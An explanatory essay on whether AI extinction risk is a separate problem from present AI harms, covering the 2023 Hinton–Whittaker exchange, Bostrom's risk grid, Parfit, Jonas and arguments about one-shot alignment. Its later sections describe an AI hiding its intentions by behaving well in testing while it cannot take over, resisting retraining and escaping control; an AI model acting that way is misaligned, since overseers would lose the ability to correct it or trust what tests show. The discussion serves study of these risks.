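# Whether irreversibility and severity make AI extinction risk a separate problem

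## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people in familiar ways. Biased systems reject loan applicants, governments use AI for surveillance, and false stories spread faster than before. Some researchers also think that a future AI, far more capable than people, could escape human control and kill everyone. The dispute is about whether to treat this risk as a separate problem from the other harms. Supporters of separate treatment argue that extinction would be the worst possible loss, and that nobody would be left to recover or learn from it. They conclude that AI extinction risk differs in kind from other AI harms and so needs its own methods and its own priority. Critics disagree for several different reasons, and not all of them think the risk is imaginary.

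### The exchange of May 2023

The disagreement reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In an interview on CNN (2023) on 2 May, Jake Tapper asked whether he wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers at the company, such as Timnit Gebru. Google had fired Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in 2020. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) attributes the firing to a paper that warned about the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. Hinton answered that these were "rather different concerns from mine" and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

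Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee who had organised colleagues against a military contract, replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She found it "stunning" that anyone could deny that present harms are existential, when they fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She also doubted the danger itself, saying that people can still unplug the servers, and argued that the alarm distracts from the handful of corporations that control the technology. In Fortune (2023), Margaret Mitchell, another researcher whom Google had forced out, similarly said that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off".

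Hinton and Whittaker disagree partly about the word "existential". Hinton calls a threat existential when it endangers the existence of humanity, and Whittaker when it endangers the existence of the people it hits, so a harm can easily be existential in her sense and not in his. They also disagree about how likely a takeover is, which no definition will settle. Hinton thinks a takeover is the more serious threat, but he does not dismiss present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes another of Hinton's remarks from 2023, that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

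On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton among the signatories, together with his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the same release the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that industry and governments should confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with misinformation, malicious use and other immediate risks. According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

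The dispute continues in similar terms. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (October 2026), Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and described what is happening as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that should bind them. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (November 2026), Mills reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had made the complaint about distraction.

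### Scope, severity and the place of irreversibility

Extinction risk is the risk that human beings die out. Existential risk is wider. Much of the literature starts from the definition in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which calls a risk existential if it could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or permanently and drastically destroy that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. The second condition includes futures that people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives two examples: AI systems permanently disempower humanity, or a totalitarian regime takes hold that nobody can ever remove. The same survey calls a risk catastrophic if the harm would reach at least about a tenth of the world's population. A disaster could therefore kill hundreds of millions of people without being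 existential, if the survivors could rebuild.

Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he saw no reason to think that the biological species is what matters. But machines that wiped out humanity would also be intelligent and come from Earth, so whether their takeover counted as an existential catastrophe would seem to depend on what they did with the future. Most people who worry about AI would call it a catastrophe regardless. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, refers to humanity instead of using Bostrom's phrase, and notes that most of the discussion about AI is framed that way too.

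Bostrom compares risks by scope (how many people a risk affects), severity (how badly it affects them) and probability (how likely it is, on the best judgement of the available evidence). Scope and severity form a grid. In its earliest version, from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), scope is personal, local or global, and severity, which he then called intensity, is endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Four examples show how the grid works, including two harms in which AI has already played a part.

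| Example | Scope | Severity | Who can recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased system gives someone a bad credit score and they lose a loan | Personal | Endurable | The person, in most cases |
| The ozone layer thins | Global | Endurable | Humanity as a whole |
| Facebook helps to spread hatred during an attempted genocide in Myanmar | Local | Terminal | The survivors and the wider world, but not the dead |
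| AI causes human extinction | Global | Terminal | Nobody |

The ozone layer is Bostrom's example. The Myanmar case comes from Scientific American, which says that a United Nations report called Facebook a "useful instrument" for spreading hate and that the company admitted its platform's role in amplifying violence. It is debatable how much of that harm AI caused, since people did the killing and had other ways to incite it. The case still belongs in the terminal column because the harm was terminal for those who died.

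Whittaker's objection also fits on this grid. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, but could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. The same event can therefore fall in two cells, depending on whose recovery one considers. He adds that an endurable risk is not necessarily acceptable or minor. Someone from one of those groups might still understandably dislike the label.

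Irreversibility has no axis of its own in either the 2002 or the 2013 version of the grid. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it on the timescale that matters, or if undoing it would be far too hard in practice. In the 2002 grid this idea is part of severity, because "terminal" already means that the victims cannot recover. In the 2013 version that level becomes "crushing", defined as death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Scope also extends across time, up to a "pan-generational" level that covers almost all future generations, so both axes now include permanence. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticises a related version of the grid for this sort of mixture, because some levels of scope describe how far a harm spreads in space and another describes how long it lasts.

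The case for treating AI extinction risk as a separate problem relies on irreversibility adding something beyond severity. Irreversibility alone does not distinguish extinction from other harms, since a fatal car crash is also irreversible for the driver. Extinction differs because nobody is left afterwards, whereas after the crash there are still relatives to compensate and engineers to redesign the car.

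For catastrophes that leave survivors, whether they can recover is a matter of probability, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this in a formula:

$$P(\text{existential catastrophe}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times (1 - Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, stops short of permanent loss. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If one thinks $Q$ is 90%, the existential risk is 1%. If the other thinks it is 99.9%, the risk is 0.01%, a hundred times smaller. They agree about how dangerous AI is in the ordinary sense and disagree only about recovery. The paper therefore argues that anyone who argues for an existential risk must explain how humanity's options would become permanently unavailable, not just describe a disaster.

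Ranking risks with the grid also requires estimates of their probability. Bostrom ranks existential risks above all others only when the probabilities are equal. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is nearly impossible can agree with how the grid classifies every risk and still choose to spend the money on fixing credit scores.

### The two research communities

The dispute is roughly between two research communities. People in AI ethics mostly study harms from current systems, such as bias, invasion of privacy, misinformation and energy use. People in AI safety mostly study what happens once AI is capable enough to compete with humanity for control, and how to prevent the worst outcomes. Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis, but relations between the two communities are worse than that suggests. He recalls a 2022 talk in which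 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then new to AI safety, admitted that he had until recently thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, and had since learned that the communities "despise each other".

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace AI safety, which they call Alignment, to old problems in control theory and a community that formed around existential risk. In their view, the conflict stems partly from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape control and partly from different moral priorities. Safety researchers tend to count everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers give more weight to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. On the grid, the first approach draws attention to scope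 and the second to how severely a harm affects particular groups.

The boundary between the camps is loose, though. Bengio is hard to place in either one, because he signed the extinction statement but, as Fortune noted that same month, had also warned for years about lost jobs, automated weapons and biased data. Many writers contrast "near-term" with "long-term" concerns, but Häggström wants to abandon these terms because many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years. Bristow and colleagues add that discrimination will also last a long time, and that a biased police system is a safety problem for the people it singles out. They also find that both camps seem to worry that design flaws built into AI today will be harder to reverse later, which would make irreversibility a concern for both sides.

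### Three claims in one

Calling AI extinction risk a separate problem can involve up to three claims, and people who make one of them often assume the others.

Part of the dispute is moral. Bostrom, like the philosopher Derek Parfit, holds that the death of everyone is a different kind of loss from the death of very many people, because it also destroys the whole future. His argument assumes, for simplicity, that lives have value, that this value adds up, and that a life counts the same no matter when someone lives it. A reader who rejects the last assumption may well reject the conclusion, or at least want a different argument for it.

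A second claim is that extinction risk can't be managed by trial and error, which is how societies have mostly learned to handle dangers such as car crashes, because the first failure would leave no one to learn from it. This claim does not depend on the value of future people. Someone could think that a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, and still agree that preventing extinction requires different methods.

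A further claim is that extinction risk deserves its own priority and institutions, with dedicated staff, money and laws. The signatories of the 2023 statement endorsed the priority but took no position on moral theory or method. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out one way to get from the moral claim to this one: if even a tiny cut in the probability of such a catastrophe has enormous expected value, then working to reduce it should plausibly be among our top priorities. This inference could fail because nobody knows how to reduce the risk, or because the same effort would do more good elsewhere. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) takes the long-term view and defends the second possibility, on the ground that many projects can shape the far future without lowering existential risk.

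People can also give priority to AI extinction risk for reasons that have little to do with the moral claim. In his CNN interview, Hinton expected countries to find it very hard to agree on matters such as robot soldiers, but thought that China and the United States might agree on preventing a takeover, since "we're all in the same boat". This is an argument for separate diplomacy because every government would lose, and it would apply just as well to a global disaster from which humanity later recovered.

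A person can accept that AI might end humanity and still deny that this risk is a separate problem. Kasirzadeh, for instance, argues that the end could come through many smaller harms that gradually weaken society, in which case work on those harms is already work on existential risk. Others accept the danger but argue that present injustice deserves equal attention, or that an unjust order that nobody could overturn would also be irreversible.

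## The case that extinction is a different kind of loss

Everyone alive today will die eventually, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people are going to die in any case, many of them horribly and too early, and that extinction seems to differ mainly in that nobody would outlive them. The usual argument for why that matters so much runs roughly like this:

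1. Whatever makes human life worth having, such as happiness or achievement, matters equally whenever it occurs.
2. If humanity avoids extinction, the future could contain far more of it than the past and present together.
3. Extinction would prevent all of that future, while the survivors of a smaller catastrophe could recover and bring most of it about.
4. Preventing a good future is a loss, over and above the deaths of the people alive at the time.
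5. Therefore extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe with survivors who could recover, even if that catastrophe killed nearly everyone.

The conclusion is only that extinction would be far worse, which is a weaker claim than that it differs in kind. A loss can differ in kind in two ways. It can destroy something irreplaceable that smaller losses leave intact, as burning the last copy of a book destroys the book, while burning any other copy destroys only some paper. Or it can outweigh any number of smaller losses. A loss can easily do the first without the second. Most people, for example, would burn the last copy of a minor novel to save a child.

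### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known version of the argument comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asks readers to compare three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. If only deaths count, they are right, because the 99% war kills 99 times as many people as the total war would add. But Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

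His reason is how much time is left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history of civilisation were a day, he writes, the part so far would be a fraction of a second. A war that killed 99% of people would still leave nearly all of that history ahead, if the survivors rebuilt.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would object that extinction vastly reduces that sum. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that destroying humanity would be by far the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. For them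 extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. Someone whose main concern is injustice could belong to this group, since extinction would leave nobody to correct existing injustices.

In the utilitarian version, extinction is enormously worse than other losses, but the difference is one of degree. The version about ideal goods comes closer to a difference in kind, because no quantity of comfortable living would make up for science or justice that never arrived. But it does not single out extinction, because a permanent dark age in which billions of people lived pleasantly and discovered nothing would destroy most of the same goods.

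### Bostrom's arithmetic

Parfit did not put a number on the difference. Bostrom did, in his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority. He assumes that the Earth could sustain at least a billion people for another billion years. With lives of about a century, that gives

$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{people} \times 10^{9}\ \text{years}}{10^{2}\ \text{years per life}} = 10^{16}\ \text{lives}$$

He then asks what a very small reduction in the risk is worth. One millionth of one percentage point is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-8}$, and so

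$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

which is a hundred million lives in expectation. "In expectation" means the number of lives multiplied by the chance of saving them. A reduction that small will almost certainly save nobody, but in the rare case where it makes the difference it saves all $10^{16}$. Anyone who ranks options by expected value should prefer it, by a factor of a hundred, to a programme that is certain to save a million people. Bostrom also gives much larger estimates, which count people on other planets and minds running on computers, but the argument works without them.

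The same figures apply to Parfit's comparison. With about eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them causes roughly eight billion deaths. A war that kills everyone causes some eighty million more and also prevents $10^{16}$ future lives, so the difference between the two wars is over a million times the difference between peace and the 99% war. That ratio depends almost entirely on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. If it would have lasted only another thousand years, again with a billion people at a time, total war would prevent $10^{10}$ future lives and the two differences would be about the same size.

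So extinction differs from other losses in degree, however large the difference. Bostrom's calculation equates a given reduction in extinction risk with a number of present lives, which would make no sense if nothing could outweigh extinction.

Bostrom also proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If nearly all the expected value depends on whether such a catastrophe happens, other effects of a decision will rarely change the ranking. For example, on the figures above, postponing a good future by ten years loses $10^{8}$ lives, the same number that cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would save in expectation. The rule therefore favours going slowly with a dangerous technology even when the gain in safety is tiny. Someone who counts only people alive now would calculate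 differently, because many of those people would die during the ten years.

When Bostrom introduced maxipok in 2002, he called it a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral aims than preventing existential disaster. He meant it to help set priorities, and someone who broke a promise or let a neighbour drown to follow it would have misunderstood him. Maxipok also treats all outcomes that avoid catastrophe as equally OK, although some would be far better than others. *Beyond Existential Risk* draws on this limitation when it recommends other ways of improving the far future.

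The rule differs from maximin, the better-known principle of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, so the worst case is always extinction. Bostrom observes that maximin then implies that everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

### What else would be lost

Many people do not accept that preventing a good future is a loss in the sense the argument requires. They think it is good to make existing people happier but neutral, in itself, to create more happy people. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. A couple who decide not to have a child wrong no one, even if the child would have had a good life. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares the case for maximising happy lives with a different reason to keep humanity going, which people who share this intuition can accept.

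Frick proposes instead that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, much like a wonder of nature or a great work of art, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. Someone who values tigers in this way wants there to be tigers in the future, but need not want as many as possible. On this view, the final value belongs to humanity itself rather than to the people who happen to make it up. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word refers to, suggests that most people already think of humanity as more like a corporate entity, which can outlast all its members, than as the set of all living humans.

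Frick's view does make extinction a different kind of loss, in the sense that something irreplaceable is lost in total war but not in the 99% war, which humanity survives. But the view gives very little guidance on how bad that loss is. A few thousand survivors might preserve humanity as well as eight billion people do, so the deaths in the 99% war must matter for some other reason, and the view provides no way to weigh them against humanity's survival. Someone could hold it and still be unsure how many lives to give up for a small improvement in humanity's chances, a question Bostrom's figures would answer by multiplication.

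The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams departs further from Parfit. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), a critical review of Parfit's book, he doubts that anyone can rank whole alternative futures as better or worse. He prefers to start from a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that people generally share. This project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, particular cultural traditions with all their historical accidents, and people's interest in the lives of their grandchildren. Adams thinks that people owe it some loyalty, and that visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect.

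Adams cares about how the future connects with the past, as well as how happy its inhabitants are. This matters when the possible cause of extinction is AI. If machines replaced humanity and were happier than people ever were, a classical utilitarian would have to count that as a gain, at least if there were enough of them. On Adams's view it could still be a disaster, because nobody would continue the lives and traditions that people had been trying to hand on.

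Extinction would end all of these projects at once, and nobody could resume them. Smaller catastrophes can also cause irreplaceable losses. A genocide can permanently end one of the cultural traditions on Adams's list, even if humanity survives. His view therefore distinguishes extinction more sharply from a disaster that every tradition can recover from than from one that destroys a people. It also remains unclear how binding the commitment is. Adams mentions that Jonathan Bennett, who appealed to much the same thing and called it a "great adventure", explicitly did not regard it as a moral obligation.

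Adams also argues with Parfit on Parfit's terms. He suggests that once enough people are alive at a time, adding more at the same quality of life does not make things better. This would undercut estimates that are large because they assume people will fill other planets. It would not affect the argument from the billion years, because it limits how many people count at one time, not how many generations count.

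If humanity is a shared project, earlier generations have a stake in it. Bostrom (2013) mentions a possible duty to look after what our ancestors passed on and hand it safely to our descendants. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), writes that an existential catastrophe would betray the trust that earlier people placed in their heirs. This reason holds even if future people have no claim on anyone, because it concerns people who did exist. It can't be a duty to preserve everything, though, since ancestors also handed down slavery and blood feuds. Extinction differs in kind from a catastrophe with survivors who carry on, because it leaves no one to pass the inheritance to, but it is unclear how much weight a duty to the dead should have against the needs of the living.

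Samuel Scheffler's argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) is about people alive now. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a long life and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In a second case, taken from a P. D. James novel, everyone becomes infertile, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Scheffler conjectures that people in either world would lose much of their confidence that what they do is worth doing. A cancer researcher might understandably stop working, but he thinks the effect would spread well beyond projects with an obvious future payoff.

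Nobody is killed in the infertility case, so if it still seems catastrophic, killing cannot be the whole reason extinction is bad. But despair does little to distinguish extinction from other catastrophes, because a war that killed 99% of people would cause plenty of it, while an extinction that took everyone by surprise would cause none. Scheffler's cases are better read as evidence that people already value humanity's survival for its own sake. This again suggests that extinction would destroy something irreplaceable, but does not settle how much weight that loss should carry.

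### Jonas and the forbidden wager

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas went furthest. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that earlier ethics had taken human existence for granted and asked only how people should treat each other. Modern technology made it possible to end human existence, so preserving it became a duty too. This duty is peculiar because without people there would be no duties at all. Jonas held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, which no utilitarian could accept. He addressed his new imperative to public policy more than to private conduct, and one version reads: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

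In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argues that nobody may stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" on a gamble (quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). He holds that humanity never has a right to suicide, even though an individual may have one in some circumstances. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst case is enough to forbid the gamble, whatever its probability. Bertrand contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves.

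Of these views, only Jonas's makes extinction a loss that nothing outweighs. This is the strongest difference in kind, but it is hard to apply. Suppose that building an advanced AI might cause extinction, and that refusing to build it leaves people with worse defences against an engineered plague that might also kill everyone. A ban on risking extinction that ignores probabilities forbids both choices. Under maxipok, we would compare the two risks and choose the smaller. A defender might answer that Jonas was attacking blind trust in progress, so his rule forbids gambling with humanity for the sake of improvement but permits taking risks to save it. That reading seems sensible, but people would still have to estimate probabilities to follow it.

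The basis for the duty is also shaky. Jonas thought that it could rest only on metaphysics. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, reconstructs his reasoning. Living things strive to keep themselves alive, so their existence is already a value for them, and from this Jonas infers that existence ought to be preferred to nothingness. But much more argument is needed to get from an organism's wanting to live to a species' obligation to survive. Bertrand objects that Jonas relies throughout on the possibility of a rational metaphysics without really establishing it. Jonas acknowledged the difficulty in the 1972 lecture, where he said that the search for a foundation was where he got "stuck".

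The word "essence" also extends his ban beyond extinction to futures in which people survive but no longer live a genuinely human life, so the ban covers something closer to existential risk.

### From "worse" to "separate"

Suppose that extinction really is far worse than anything else AI could do. It does not follow that it needs its own methods and its own priority. Insurers charge more to cover a mansion than a cottage, but they do not need a different branch of mathematics for it. A government could similarly give extinction an enormous weight and go on using the same regulators, tests and budgets for every AI harm. To get to separation, the argument needs a further premise:

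1. Extinction would be far worse than any AI harm from which people could recover.
2. The methods and institutions that deal with other AI harms would leave the risk of extinction too high, and dedicated work would lower it further.
3. Therefore AI extinction risk needs its own methods and its own priority.

The second premise is a claim about AI and institutions, so moral philosophy cannot establish it. A huge loss makes the premise easier to satisfy, because even a slight reduction in the risk would be worth a great deal, but dedicated work would still have to achieve that reduction.

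In 2002, Bostrom called existential risks "a different kind of beast" to explain why people can't necessarily rely on institutions and attitudes that grew out of other dangers. He argued that nobody can learn from extinction, and suggested that human fear may be badly calibrated to a disaster that nobody has ever seen. When he turned to future generations, he wrote only that counting them multiplies the harm by another factor. He also described protection against existential risk as a global public good, which markets may undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Cuts in carbon emissions are a public good too, so this does not set existential risk apart.

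For AI, the premise is more plausible for some routes to extinction than for others. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, examine loss of control over a powerful system, an arms race, and the use of AI in weapons. They concentrate on loss of control because it is new with AI, while the other two have a lot in common with older technologies such as nuclear weapons. They also think AI is more likely to kill everyone indirectly, by damaging what people need to survive, than directly. If the danger is a system that pursues its own goals and that nobody can stop, checking loan decisions for bias will do little to prevent it, and dedicated research is the obvious response. If AI instead sets off an arms race that ends in nuclear war, much of the protection will have to come from the diplomats and arms controllers who already work to prevent such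 a war.

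## The case that an unrecoverable outcome needs its own methods

After a plane crash, investigators recover the wreckage, work out what failed, and tell every airline with the same aircraft to fix it. Car makers, hospitals and chemical plants learned much of what they know about safety the same way, usually after people had died. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists hazards that people have learned to manage like this, from poisonous foods to smallpox and Chernobyl. Because nobody could learn from extinction afterward, he asks for foresight and a willingness to act before a disaster happens, and to bear the moral and economic costs of doing so.

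Learning from an accident requires both survivors and the power to change something afterwards. People living under a regime that nobody could remove might understand exactly how it came about and still be unable to act on what they had learned.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a company deploys an AI system 1,000 times and nothing terrible happens. Let $p$ be the chance of failure in each deployment, and assume that the deployments are independent and alike. The chance of $n$ deployments without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

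$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. With $n = 1{,}000$, the record rules out failure rates above about 0.3% but not lower ones. If the true rate were 0.3%, the next thousand deployments would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A company whose chatbot misquotes its refund policy can tolerate that risk, because it can apologise and retrain the model.

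In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. He puts that rate at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Showing a rate that low from track record alone would take thirty million accident-free deployments, all similar to the one people were worried about.

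Price also discusses the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after 24 successful shuttle flights. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Both figures were consistent with the flight record, since 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12%. The engineers who opposed the launch had a better kind of evidence, because they knew how the rubber seals in the boosters behaved in the cold. They had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier.

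Small risks also add up over time. If the chance of ruin is 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through a century is

$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

A constant 0.5% yearly risk of ruin, which most people would ignore in any single year, adds up to a 39% chance over a century. A recoverable disaster with the same yearly probability would be just as likely to happen at least once, but people would investigate the first one, and the risk in the remaining years would presumably fall. With ruin, the risk has to fall before the first event. If it started at 0.5% and halved every decade, the chance of surviving the century would be about 93%.

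For humanity to have a 99% chance of surviving the century, the risk of extinction would need to stay at about 0.01% a year. Demonstrating a risk that low from the historical record would take 30,000 years without human extinction. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the yearly risk from AI. The record is also biased, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, whatever the risk was.

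### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and After, when a superintelligence exists that would succeed if it tried. Researchers can test methods of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its designers intended) only Before, but the methods have to work After, on the first critical try.

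The book's online supplement, which a commenter reproduces under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares testing an AI in a laboratory to making a co-worker, Bob, mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse his power as dictator of a country. This is a poor test, because the townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the job. Similarly, an AI that reasons well can infer that it can't take over while it is in the laboratory, so its good behaviour there doesn't show what it would do if it could.

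*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and describes its three engineering comparisons. Defects in space probes often show up only after launch, nuclear reactions can happen too fast for the people supervising them to respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker. With AI, the attacker might be the system that the defences are supposed to contain.

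Yudkowsky develops the first comparison in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander so that they could update its software from Earth after it reached Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to help with a failing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that they could not send another update, and they never regained contact.

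By the same reasoning, an AI catastrophe could become irreversible well before anyone dies, once people lose the ability to shut the system down or retrain it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because NASA could build more probes. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says such failures are final for the mission but not for humanity.

Yudkowsky says events can unfold over time and researchers can learn some things beforehand, even if there is only "one try". France, for example, spent eleven years preparing for a German invasion, drew on its experience of the First World War, and fought many engagements in 1940. It still had only one try at avoiding conquest, and some of what its generals had learned was wrong.

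Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022) that he cares about alignment mainly because misaligned AI systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Companies can also use alignment techniques to stop chatbots from being offensive. Christiano worried that if companies held up extremely cautious chatbots as key successes of alignment, people who found the chatbots frustrating would turn against the whole idea.

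The distinction affects how to measure success as well as public relations. A technique that makes a chatbot polite has worked on a system that its developers can retrain whenever they like, but it may not work on a system that could resist retraining. Stephen Casper replied that he agreed with the worry about a backlash, but not with any general notion that existential safety work is separate from work on near-term problems. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on that notion, since researchers can use one experiment for both purposes as long as they judge the result by a different standard for each.

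### Methods that do not wait for an accident

The obvious change is to require developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. They can now mostly release a model, watch what goes wrong, and patch it. Price defends such a shift in the burden of proof with an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

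Developers would also need wide safety margins. If a model appears in tests to fall just short of being able to escape its developers' control, they should restrict it as if it could, because the tests are imprecise and later users may find capabilities that the testers missed. Wide margins have drawbacks, such as delaying some useful products and preventing the release of others.

Without outcome statistics, people would have to reason from models and from precursors, which are smaller events of the same type. Bostrom notes that impacts by smaller meteors help to quantify the chance of one large enough to destroy the species, but that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Models can sometimes be used instead. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Experiments with smaller fires could not have settled the question,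 so physicists had to calculate whether it would happen.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a "pathway-and-barrier approach". An analyst splits a route to extinction into steps, such as a first failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it, and failure to recover, and then asks for separate evidence about each. Blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that route, even if nobody can estimate the overall probability. But other routes may remain open, and a single weakness can disable several barriers at once.

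Regulators of reactors and aircraft already use all of these methods, so extinction risk doesn't exactly need methods of its own, but it does need different methods from the ones that suit a biased loan system. An accident may eventually show engineers that they underestimated the chance of a meltdown, but nobody would survive human extinction to check a model of it against what happened.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has a theory of AI comparable to nuclear physics. Kraus explains that engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers automatically, and can't tell from those numbers how the model will behave. If nobody can yet demonstrate that a very capable system is safe, requiring a demonstration amounts to banning such systems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and want an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence. Anyone who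 wants to require a demonstration without imposing a ban has to say what evidence would be enough.

### Will smaller failures come first?

The main reply is that smaller failures will teach people what they need to know before a fatal one is possible. One participant in the discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues this by extending the story of Bob. The participant says there would really be many generations of Bobs, each given longer tasks and more responsibility than the last, perhaps first as an intern, then a manager, and eventually a real mayor. For a Bob to become dictator without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The participant accepts that humanity could end badly, but expects that it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

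Another commenter points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A new environment can differ in many ways that don't matter, so the difference between Before and After doesn't by itself show that alignment methods will fail. Kraus similarly finds that Yudkowsky and Soares don't clearly explain why they expect a sharp division between AI that people can safely study and AI that could kill everyone. If capabilities rise gradually, each generation of systems might help researchers align the next.

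Yudkowsky answers that gradual change doesn't guarantee time to adapt. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, and France still couldn't rebuild its defences between the first and the second. Other defenders of the book say that researchers can improve their monitoring after every failure they catch, but that the monitoring isn't really tested until a system could take over. An earlier system might never plan a takeover simply because it can't win yet. Repairs could even make things worse if developers keep removing the failures they can see and leave the ones they can't.

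This answer shows that smaller failures might not be sufficient, but it does not show that they won't be. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that the disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Neither side has measured this. Good behaviour in today's models doesn't settle the question either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses serious worry about future ones.

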